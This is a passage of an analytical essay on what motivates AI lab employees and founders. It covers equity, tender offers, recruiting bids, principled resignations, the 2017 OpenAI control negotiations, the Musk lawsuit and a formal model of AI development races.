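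Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no open market for them. Some companies arrange occasional sales, called tender offers, in which staff can sell to outside investors. OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. The company decides when a sale takes place and who may join it, which gives it some power even over former employees, who have to consider whether criticizing the company would keep them out of the next sale.

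A stock market listing eventually ends that power by letting shareholders sell to anyone, but not on the first day. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) explains that most holders of Anthropic stock must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to 365. The price moves in the meantime. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $87.64 two sessions later, a fall of about 10%, which would take more than $4 million off a $44 million stake. An employee who thinks the company is behaving dangerously therefore has a financial reason to wait until spring to say so.

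Once people can sell their equity, it may start to make leaving easier, because someone with $44 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle or out of boredom.

Equity can also retain employees who don't want the money for themselves. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. The company matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. A long-serving employee who pledges $1 million of stock directs $4 million to charity, but loses that chance by leaving before the stock vests. An altruist with many causes to fund might find it harder to leave than someone who wants the money for a single personal purchase.

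### The bidding for researchers

In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg tested how far money could move people when he recruited for a new superintelligence lab at Meta. Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, but that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. At least seven OpenAI researchers then joined Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the new lab's chief scientist. Lucas Beyer, who also moved from OpenAI, denied receiving a $100 million bonus.

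Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, is the clearest example of money changing a decision. He reportedly turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted when the company doubled the offer to about $250 million. The employer and the work were the same in both offers, but Zuckerberg met Deitke in person before the second one, so personal attention may also have helped.

Other people refused. Amodei said some Anthropic employees would not even talk to Zuckerberg, and that Anthropic would not raise anyone's pay to match an outside offer. Two researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Meta went back within about a month. However, OpenAI gave special bonuses to roughly 1,000 researchers and engineers that August, evidently because it did not expect devotion to the mission to keep all of them.

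In retention figures from the same year, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

Anthropic's mission may help explain its high retention, but its shares were also rising very fast, which would give staff a financial reason to stay. DeepMind pays in Alphabet stock, which could not be expected to multiply in value like a startup's, yet its retention was nearly as high. That suggests high retention doesn't require fast-growing equity. However, DeepMind's British staff have had contracts that can stop them from joining a competitor for months after they leave, so its retention may partly reflect a lack of alternatives.

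A refusal of Meta's money is also weaker evidence than it sounds if the person already holds valuable stock. Take a researcher at a private lab with $10 million of vested stock and $20 million unvested, who receives an offer of $50 million. The vested stock belongs to the researcher either way. If the lab's shares triple while the rest vests, then

staying yields 3 × ($10 million + $20 million) = $90 million

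leaving yields 3 × $10 million + $50 million = $80 million

and a person who cared only about money would refuse. If the shares merely double, leaving pays better, $70 million against $60 million. On the logarithmic scale that is a gain of only about 0.15, which a more pleasant boss could outweigh. To interpret a refusal, we would need to know how much stock the person stood to forfeit and what they expected it to be worth, and outsiders rarely know either.

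Andrew Tulloch's case illustrates the problem. Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. He reportedly refused a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description of the offer. Investors had just valued the startup at $12 billion. A 5% stake, for example, would have been worth $600 million on paper and would have needed to grow to only two and a half times that value to match the reported offer. Tulloch joined Meta a couple of months later anyway, on undisclosed terms. In January 2026, two more of the startup's co-founders returned to OpenAI.

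The Anthropic employees who stayed have done extremely well financially. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in early 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed. Employees could not have been sure of that rise, so some may have believed they were giving up a fortune for a cause, while others may have stayed because they expected their equity to grow.

### The staff letter of November 2023

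Financial interest and principle were also hard to separate when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter warning that they might resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal.

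The signers accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, but they also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from the staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times what the company had been worth early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

The sale gave most of the staff a similar reason to sign, whatever their beliefs. But people might also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, annoyance that the board would not explain itself, or discomfort at being one of the few names missing. They also risked little by signing, because they said only that they might leave, and Microsoft had promised to match their pay. We would have learned more about their motives if the board had held out and they had had to give up their OpenAI shares.

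Saving the company and saving the share sale required the same thing of staff, so the letter doesn't show which mattered more to them. It is better evidence of leverage over the board, because the dismissal threatened the wealth of almost everyone the board needed to keep the company running.

### Resigning at a price

Kokotajlo's refusal to promise not to disparage OpenAI set money against the freedom to speak. Departing staff who would not sign lost their equity, Quartz reported. This was harsher than ordinary vesting, because it threatened shares that people had already earned. Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, has said that the $2 million at risk made up roughly 85% of his family's net worth. On the logarithmic scale, losing 85% of one's wealth is a loss of

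ln(1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.9

which is larger than the gain from going from $3 billion to $10 billion.

OpenAI dropped the policy after the terms became public, as Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* notes. It promised not to cancel vested equity, even for people who had not signed, so Kokotajlo did not lose the money he had risked, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. His refusal is also hard to explain as selfish, because staying silent would have kept the money safe and he could not have known that the public would take much interest in what he said.

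That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures would not be enough to change this. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

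The signers asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk and to stop using vested equity to punish critics. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and protection for people who went public after those channels failed. The letter is mostly testimony about how insiders saw their employers, and they may have been unusually critical because they had chosen to speak out.

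Four of the signers still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. The only current employee to sign by name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. Alphabet's shares trade publicly, so a Google employee can sell vested stock without an invitation to a private sale. This is the pattern one would expect if control over share sales discouraged people from speaking, but five people are far too few to prove that it did, and OpenAI's staff may have been more afraid of losing their jobs.

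Coxon gave up unvested stock when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of it would have vested. Alexander's estimate that Coxon probably gave up millions is plausible, but Mills gives no figure. If his grant were worth $8 million over four years, for example, he would have given up all of it, though most would have been payment for work he had not yet done. If he had stayed two more months, he would have received the first six months' share, or $1 million.

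The timing of Coxon's resignation is the most persuasive detail. Someone who wanted both money and attention could have waited until November, collected the first shares and resigned just before the listing, when press attention was greatest. Because he left early, Coxon could say he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, which made him a more credible witness.

Coxon still owns equity from his time at OpenAI, so he was not risking his whole livelihood as Kokotajlo nearly was. His resignation also made him famous, and his announcement drew more than 115 million views within about a day. Recognition could therefore explain some of what he did, although he could hardly have planned on an audience of that size. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He apparently left because he feared that pressure to race would make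 it cut corners later.

### Altman's lack of equity

Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, unlike its president, Greg Brockman. He said in an interview that he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup fund he used to run (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). In the past he has said this was because OpenAI's board needed a majority of directors with no financial interest. If so, going without shares helped him keep a seat on the board, which gave him some control instead of money.

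In September 2024, press reports said that OpenAI was discussing giving Altman a stake of about 7%. He denied any plan to give him a stake that size, and the October 2025 restructuring left him without shares. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 7% would be worth about $60 billion. Altman now calls not taking equity a mistake, because it makes people suspicious. He told an interviewer that money had once motivated him a lot, but that there was nothing more he wanted to buy. Asked whether he did it for power, he said that "would be closer to true", and added that he had the most interesting job in the world and wanted to leave a mark.

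The answer was surprisingly unflattering, which makes it somewhat more believable. It also fits the logarithmic picture, in which more money makes little difference to a man who is already rich. But it is still a chief executive's account of himself, and Musk's lawyer challenged Altman's candor on this subject when Musk's suit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026. The lawyer pressed Altman about his 2023 Senate testimony, in which he said he had no equity in OpenAI and did not mention his indirect interest, The Mendocino Voice reported.

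Altman can also profit from OpenAI's business without owning any of OpenAI. A document shown at the trial listed his holdings, worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). That would be about half of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in.

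These holdings could distort his decisions more than OpenAI stock would. If OpenAI overpays a supplier, OpenAI's shareholders lose money, while someone who owns part of the supplier and none of OpenAI gains. Recusal addresses conflicts over particular contracts but is less effective against a general incentive to see OpenAI grow and spend.

Altman's position also affects how to read his decision to delay OpenAI's listing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that he put the listing on hold in September 2026 and said that safety should come first. Most founders would be postponing an enormous payday, but the delay costs Altman little directly and mainly makes his staff and investors wait.

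### The Anthropic founders' pledges

By contrast, Anthropic's seven founders have very large stakes and have promised to give most of them away. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the company's filing that each founder owns about 240 million shares. At the $83 offering price, each stake was worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, about $112 billion in total. Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

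A founder who keeps the promise will still have about $4 billion. On the logarithmic scale, giving up 80% of a fortune is a loss of ln(5), or about 1.6, which is less than Kokotajlo risked with his $2 million. As a sign of what a person is willing to give up, his sacrifice was larger, though the comparison is a little unfair to the founders because $112 billion can do vastly more good than $2 million.

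The pledges aren't binding, either. Canelakes quotes Anthropic's description of them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The pledges have some force because breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing, but the founders could have made a firmer commitment. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who were early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit from it personally.

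The founders would lose little control by giving. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each of them keeps a say in the 50.1% vote as long as they hold 2% of the shares they had at the listing. If all seven carry out the pledge, it will be good evidence that they care about something more than personal wealth, but it will not show whether that something is a cause or control.

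Very little of the money has reached anyone so far. Pollard mentions only one gift from a founder, a donation to a government-backed savings program for children, which the US Treasury secretary had announced but which had not yet been made. The founders' shares are under the longest sale restrictions, so the lack of large gifts in the first weeks after the listing is not a sign of bad faith. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, gave Pollard a reason for caution about the long run, saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

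Anthropic has gone further than its founders by putting 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The stake was worth about $74 billion four days after the listing, and the fund has no timetable for paying anything out. The company also promised $50 million to a fund for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, of which the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other groups. Gifts of company stock dilute all the shareholders, and the founders own only about a tenth of the shares, so other shareholders bear about nine-tenths of the cost.

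Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, roughly a tenth of what they reportedly own. That is generous by ordinary standards, though the company's matching makes giving cheaper, and the pledges leave employees with most of their wealth.

### Why people join, and why they stay

Surveys have seldom asked AI workers why they do the job. Alexander cites a large survey of AI researchers, but it covered what they expected from AI, and most of them were academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked recent PhD graduates in AI from leading American programs where they would like to work. They preferred universities and large technology companies to startups and government. Pay can't easily explain the appeal of universities,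 and economists have found that some scientists accept lower salaries for the freedom to publish. But the graduates answered before anyone was offering researchers $250 million, so preferences may have changed since.

That leaves the individual cases, and they are a badly skewed sample. A resignation on principle can make the news around the world, while a decision to stay for the stock makes no news at all. Imagine that 500 people at a lab think seriously about leaving because of the danger. Money persuades 450 of them to stay, 50 leave, and five of those explain themselves in public. Outsiders will see five people who put their beliefs ahead of money and none of the 450 who did the reverse. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

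People who quietly decide to stay can also have better motives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed. Someone who shares Coxon's fears might stay because their stock has not vested, or because the dangerous work will go on regardless and it seems better to influence it from inside. Many of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing face the same choice. Both reasons lead to the same behavior, and people may not be sure which one motivates them.

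The end of Anthropic's sale restrictions in spring 2027 will partly test how much money influences its staff. If many of its safety researchers resign soon after they can sell, and then criticize the company, money was probably keeping some of them from doing so earlier. If they retire instead, the stock was probably a large part of why they stayed. It will be harder to argue that those who remain with tens of millions of dollars in the bank are working for the money, although by then some of them will be waiting for newer grants to vest.

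## Control and rivalry among AI founders

If Anthropic's founders keep their pledges, they will give away most of their money but still control the company, and nobody can yet tell how much they value that control. There is better evidence about OpenAI's founders. In 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever negotiated over shares and votes at the same time, mostly in writing, and Musk's lawsuit later made many of their messages public.

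### The negotiations of 2017

Rivalry was part of OpenAI from the start, alongside a public purpose and the prospect of high pay. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He also proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world while the people building it received "startup-like compensation if it works". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record.

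Two years later, the founders needed far more money than donors were giving. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it, all four founders agreed that a for-profit company was the next step. They then spent six weeks arguing about who would own and run it.

OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. The evidence for the share demand is a message in which Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%.

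OpenAI's summary presents Musk's position on control less fairly than the email it relies on. It quotes him as wanting to "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but omits his qualification, "but this will change quickly", which appears in the full email OpenAI printed further down. Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the other founders three. The board would then grow to perhaps sixteen members, leaving him with a quarter of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level".

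However, under the terms in the same email, all but one of the existing directors would have had to approve each new member. Musk's four appointees could have blocked any new member, so his control would have shrunk only as fast as he allowed.

OpenAI also says Musk told the others on a call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. With a 55% stake, he would have reached that sum once the company was worth about $145 billion, ignoring dilution by later investors. If the account is right, Musk wanted the money for a purpose that had little to do with AI. The account comes from his opponents, though Brockman's notes from November 2017 support part of it. They record Zilis saying that Musk would not put his own money into OpenAI because he was "not going to give up on mars".

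OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he needed full control because he had been "burned" without it before, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. These details also come from a company he was suing. Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley* is a less partisan source. In an excerpt published by Big Think, Rivlin describes Musk proposing either to take a majority stake and run OpenAI alongside his other companies or to fold it into Tesla.

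Musk's later conduct suggests that shares alone did not interest him much. OpenAI says it offered him equity several times after it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and he declined. He seems to have refused money that came without control, though he may also have expected the shares to be worth little. In December 2018 he had put the probability of OpenAI mattering, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%". That pessimism is a weaker explanation for why he still held no stake after Altman renewed the offer in October 2022, when investors were valuing OpenAI in the billions. Pride or a wish to stay free to criticize could explain it.

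### The email of September 20, 2017

The negotiations ended because of an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. Sutskever and Brockman had been about to commit to a deal, but the day before the email they had realized they were making a mistake.

They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he didn't want to control the finished AGI and that he hated being a chief executive, but he had also insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They expected him to keep his power when AGI came close, whatever he intended in 2017. Musk had apparently argued that their freedom to quit would protect them, but they replied that by then the company would matter more than any individual in it.

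Musk, Sutskever and Brockman all feared that Hassabis, at DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman argued that it made no sense to respond by building a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman about his motives, writing that they couldn't fully trust his judgment because "we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity that training is designed to minimize, so they were asking what he was trying to achieve. They did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and said his reasons had changed. They also asked: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" Both were among his closest colleagues, and they were asking in private, with good reason to want an answer. If they couldn't identify his motives,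 outsiders should not be very confident that they can.

The writers admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, which was why they had not pushed harder on control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

People seldom admit this in writing, and the admission embarrassed them in front of the two men whose respect they most wanted, so it is stronger evidence than a mission statement. It also shows that money can influence people without a bribe, which is easy to overlook. They expected to do well financially, so they stopped thinking about who would be in charge and accepted a possible dictatorship.

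Once they thought it over, Brockman and Sutskever sent an email that put both their stakes and Musk's funding at risk. Under one proposal, according to Local News Matters, Musk would have held a bare majority and the two of them 11% each. They may have hoped for a better deal, since they asked to meet that same day, and admitting greed can be a tactful way to reopen terms one has nearly accepted. Still, they wrote that they would give up equity and personal control to keep working with Musk, which would be an odd offer from people who mainly wanted to be rich.

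Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for their startup. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a private journal during these months, and Musk's lawyers obtained it. In the best-known entry, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) dates the entry to September 2017, the month of the email, though Local News Matters dates it to August.

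The rest of the entry makes it harder to read as simple greed. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Brockman writing that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Brockman wanted both independence and money, and the entry does not show which he would have given up for the other.

OpenAI's 2026 rebuttal printed longer passages from November 2017 but did not address the line about $1 billion. Musk's filing had quoted Brockman as writing that if they became a "b-corp" (a public benefit corporation) three months after promising to remain a nonprofit, "then it was a lie". OpenAI says that Brockman was explaining why they should not make the promise and that they never made it. Roytburg reports that the entry followed a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI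 would stay a nonprofit. The entry fits either account, so its meaning depends on what Brockman and Altman told Musk at the meeting.

In OpenAI's version, Brockman ranked a b-corp with a suitable control structure as the best option, followed by a well-funded nonprofit and then quitting to start something new. He also wrote that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla". A nonprofit offered no equity, while Tesla could offer shares and, according to OpenAI, an immediate budget of $1 billion. In that comparison, Brockman seems to have ranked independence from Musk above money. But his first choice, the b-corp, would have offered both, and Roytburg quotes another entry from that month: "It would be nice to be making the billions."

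In May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI, for which he had paid nothing, was worth nearly $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman whether he had given back the $29 billion beyond his old target, and Brockman conceded that he had not. The Information reports that Musk's side contrasted this fortune with OpenAI's founding documents, which ruled out running it to make anyone rich.

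Brockman told the court that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, conceding that he wanted the money as a reward. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that he also called the line an "expression of a frustration, not a plan". Both explanations of the entry could be true. Molo's question about the $29 billion was effective in court but is weak evidence of Brockman's motives in 2017, because people can become rich from work they would have done for less. It does suggest that he was reluctant to give up the money in 2026.

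Hedley's recollection, published by *The New Yorker* in April 2026, is about the same year as the journal and closely matches it. Brockman's two questions, how to raise more money and how to win, reflect the same two concerns as the journal. But Hedley was not a neutral witness by the time the recollection was published. A year earlier, Newsday reports, Hedley and nine other former employees had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring. Hedley was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". The recollection may be accurate, but campaigners are more likely to remember and repeat remarks that support their campaign.

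### What the verdict settled

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. On May 18 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

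The verdict did not settle the question of motive. The jurors found that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about for more than three years before he filed in 2024. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that the verdict form contained answers only to the questions about timing. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

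A verdict on the merits would have been only slightly better evidence of motive. The jury would have been deciding whether Musk's $38 million in donations came with binding conditions and whether OpenAI broke them. People can break or keep such conditions whether they are idealistic or greedy.

Musk's motives for suing are just as unclear. He asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, which is evidence against a purely financial motive. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the for-profit structure, which would have severely weakened the main competitor of his own company, xAI. In February 2025, while the case was pending, a group he led offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and OpenAI's board refused. The bid could have been a serious attempt to gain control. It could also have been a way to make OpenAI's restructuring more expensive,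 because the nonprofit could cite the offer when valuing its stake.

Musk and OpenAI each chose which records to publicize, and both sometimes cut them in ways that changed the meaning. In his filing, Musk said he had insisted that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes of the call, he was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a b-corp or an ordinary corporation that would still be philanthropic in spirit. A few days later, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for this purpose. OpenAI shortened Musk's sentence about control, did not mention Brockman's billion, and blacked out parts of the emails it published.

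Because of this selection, the quarrel may look worse in the record than it was. Lawyers search thousands of ordinary messages for the few that make an opponent look greedy or power-hungry. The most reliable passages are probably those that damage the side that published them, such as the admission about equity, which OpenAI itself released.

### Cowen's argument

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks rivalries among founders explain the AI industry better than greed does. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) starts from Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*. Cowen says the book's major theme is the competition between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) likewise presents the book as an account of the feuds that drive the race. According to the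 publisher's description on NetGalley, the book also covers the disagreements that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI.

Cowen concludes that "it is too cynical to think it is just about the money". He argues that the three men already have plenty of money, and that each sincerely believes the world will be better off if his own company wins. He considers them selfish "along the metric of power", by which he means the ability to achieve things, without implying coercion. They also think that their power and the world's good are closely aligned. So he believes they worry about safety, as they say, but he thinks they worry even more about losing.

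The 2017 emails support him. Sutskever and Brockman feared a dictatorship under Hassabis and then under Musk, and Altman wanted to beat Google even before OpenAI existed. All three wrote these messages before the AI fortunes were made and did not expect the public to read them.

Cowen's premise about wealth is weaker. The logarithmic picture supports it for private comfort, but the wealth of all three has kept growing, and none has stopped wanting more for his company. A headline in the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* calls Musk the first trillionaire. Musk plans to build a city on Mars, so he may feel short of money at almost any level of wealth. Cowen could answer that Musk wants money for what it can do, which is close to what Cowen means by power. But if "power" covers every use of money except consumption, very few billionaires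 could count as motivated by money, and the theory becomes hard to refute.

The founders' sincerity also does not make them right. Each of the three believes that his company would be the best winner, and at most one of them can be correct. When rivals tell a journalist about one another's faults, they are also giving the most flattering available reason for their own ambition. Cowen allows for some of this when he says they link selfishness and altruism "correctly or not". He would prefer all the leading companies, including Google and Meta, to finish roughly level, but none of the founders whose sincerity he accepts is aiming for that.

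### Whether compute spending reveals a motive

Cowen argues that any theory fails if it can't explain why the race to invest in compute continued, and even intensified, while the leaders talked about a pause. He is right to trust this spending more than speeches, because compute costs money.

But a desire for profit also predicts the spending. Suppose a lab buys compute in blocks that cost $10 billion each. It expects the first block to bring in $30 billion, the next $15 billion and the third $8 billion. A lab that wants only profit will buy two blocks, but one that would also pay at least $2 billion to get ahead of its rivals will buy three. We could therefore infer a wish to win from spending if we knew that a lab was buying compute it expected to lose money on.

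Outsiders can't see that, because they don't know what the lab expects. A profit-seeking lab that thinks the third block will bring in $12 billion will also buy three, and will look just like the lab that cares about winning. Forecasts of AI revenue vary so widely that someone could honestly expect almost any level of spending to be profitable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a financial explanation of the race when he testified for Musk. He said that the first few companies to build AGI could "control a majority of economic activity on the planet", and that stakes this large could make safety a secondary consideration. He agreed that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were building AGI.

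Spending by other companies is another reason not to read too much into purchases of compute. Microsoft and Amazon have bought enormous amounts of it, although their chief executives play little part in the feuds that Roose describes. Ordinary commercial hopes, or the fear of losing customers, seem to be enough to explain these purchases.

Mergers would be a better test. Two labs that wanted only profit could train one model instead of two and stop undercutting each other's prices, if competition regulators let them. Founders who distrust each other would refuse even a very profitable merger. The only such approach so far came in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Reuters reported at the time that the board asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and leading the combined company, and that he declined. His refusal fits Cowen's theory, but OpenAI's staff were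 threatening to leave that week, so a careful profit-seeker might have declined as well.

### What founders usually give up for control

Like other founders, AI founders have to choose between wealth and control. Noam Wasserman, who studied startups at Harvard Business School, described this as a choice between being "rich" and being "king". Founders who want a company to grow need investors, skilled managers and partners, who usually want a say in return. A founder who shares control can own part of a bigger company than one who insists on keeping it.

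Wasserman's largest test, *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), used data on 6,130 American startups. He compared the value investors put on each company before adding their own money with whether the founders still controlled the board and whether one of them was still chief executive. Each additional level of founder control went with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. If the two reductions compound, a company whose founders kept both the board and the chief executive position was valued at 31% to 39% less than one whose founders had given up both.

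A founder who sells fewer shares can end up richer even if the company is worth less. For example, a 40% stake in a company worth $65 million is worth $26 million, while a 25% stake in a company worth $100 million is worth $25 million. Wasserman's book *The Founder's Dilemmas* (2012) therefore compares the value of founders' own stakes. Founders who had kept both kinds of control held shares worth about half as much as those who had given up both.

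It is less certain that control caused the difference. Investors may avoid weak companies, whose founders then stay in charge because nobody has offered to replace them. Wasserman's figures also don't show whether founders knowingly gave up value to keep control or wrongly thought they were the best managers available. His earlier study of 212 startups, in *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), gives more direct evidence of what founders wanted. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and four out of five of those who stepped down were forced out. Most founders evidently did not want to give up the job for a more valuable company.

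These results make it plausible that Musk would have accepted a smaller OpenAI in order to run it, since many founders of more ordinary companies have made similar choices. The results are less informative about today's frontier labs, because founders can keep control and still get rich when investors compete to get in. Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the votes and still sold shares at one of the highest valuations in history, and Zuckerberg has kept control of Meta for two decades. Founders in that position give up very little to keep control, so their choice to keep it is very weak evidence of how much they value it.

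Wasserman also doesn't ask why founders want control. A founder who enjoys giving orders would look the same in his data as one who fears that investors would make the product dangerous.

### Why racing does not reveal a motive

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used a simple mathematical model to show how people with different motives can end up in the same race.

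In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI is safe. A team that skips every precaution has s = 0 and causes a disaster if it wins.

Each team values the outcomes as follows:

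- 1 if it builds a safe AI itself
- 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI
- 0 if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins so long as the AI is safe. At e = 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower accepts defeat, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

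s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ ÷ e

The leader can therefore be no safer than Δ ÷ e without tempting the follower to take fewer precautions and overtake it. A larger lead lets the leader be more careful, while greater enmity forces it to be less careful to stay ahead. The table shows the risk of disaster when the leader is as safe as this limit allows. The last column averages that risk over all possible leads when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

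| Enmity (e) | Risk when the lead is 0.2 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 42% |
| 1 | 80% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding more teams can also increase the danger, as can giving teams better information about each other's progress. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut its precautions to the exact level needed to win.

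The model does not specify where e comes from. A team may dislike losing because the winner will take the profits, as in Russell's testimony, or because it thinks the winner will become a tyrant, as Sutskever and Brockman feared. It may also simply hate the other team. If each of these motives produces an e of 0.5, the teams will take the same risks. We can therefore infer that labs care who wins from the fact that they race, but we cannot infer why they care.

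The cause of a rivalry between labs would affect what could reduce it. If two labs each owned half of the other, neither would lose much money when the other won, so a purely financial rivalry would nearly disappear, while one based on distrust would continue as before. Google is a partial example, because it owns a large stake in Anthropic and still competes with it. But it is a weak test, because the stake is well short of half and Google has a search business to defend.

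In the model, teams move once, can't negotiate and face no government, and safety always slows them down. Real labs can sign agreements, and safer products sometimes sell better. These simplifications affect the size of the risk more than the point about motives, since adding a regulator would not show why a team wanted to win.

### What states want from AI

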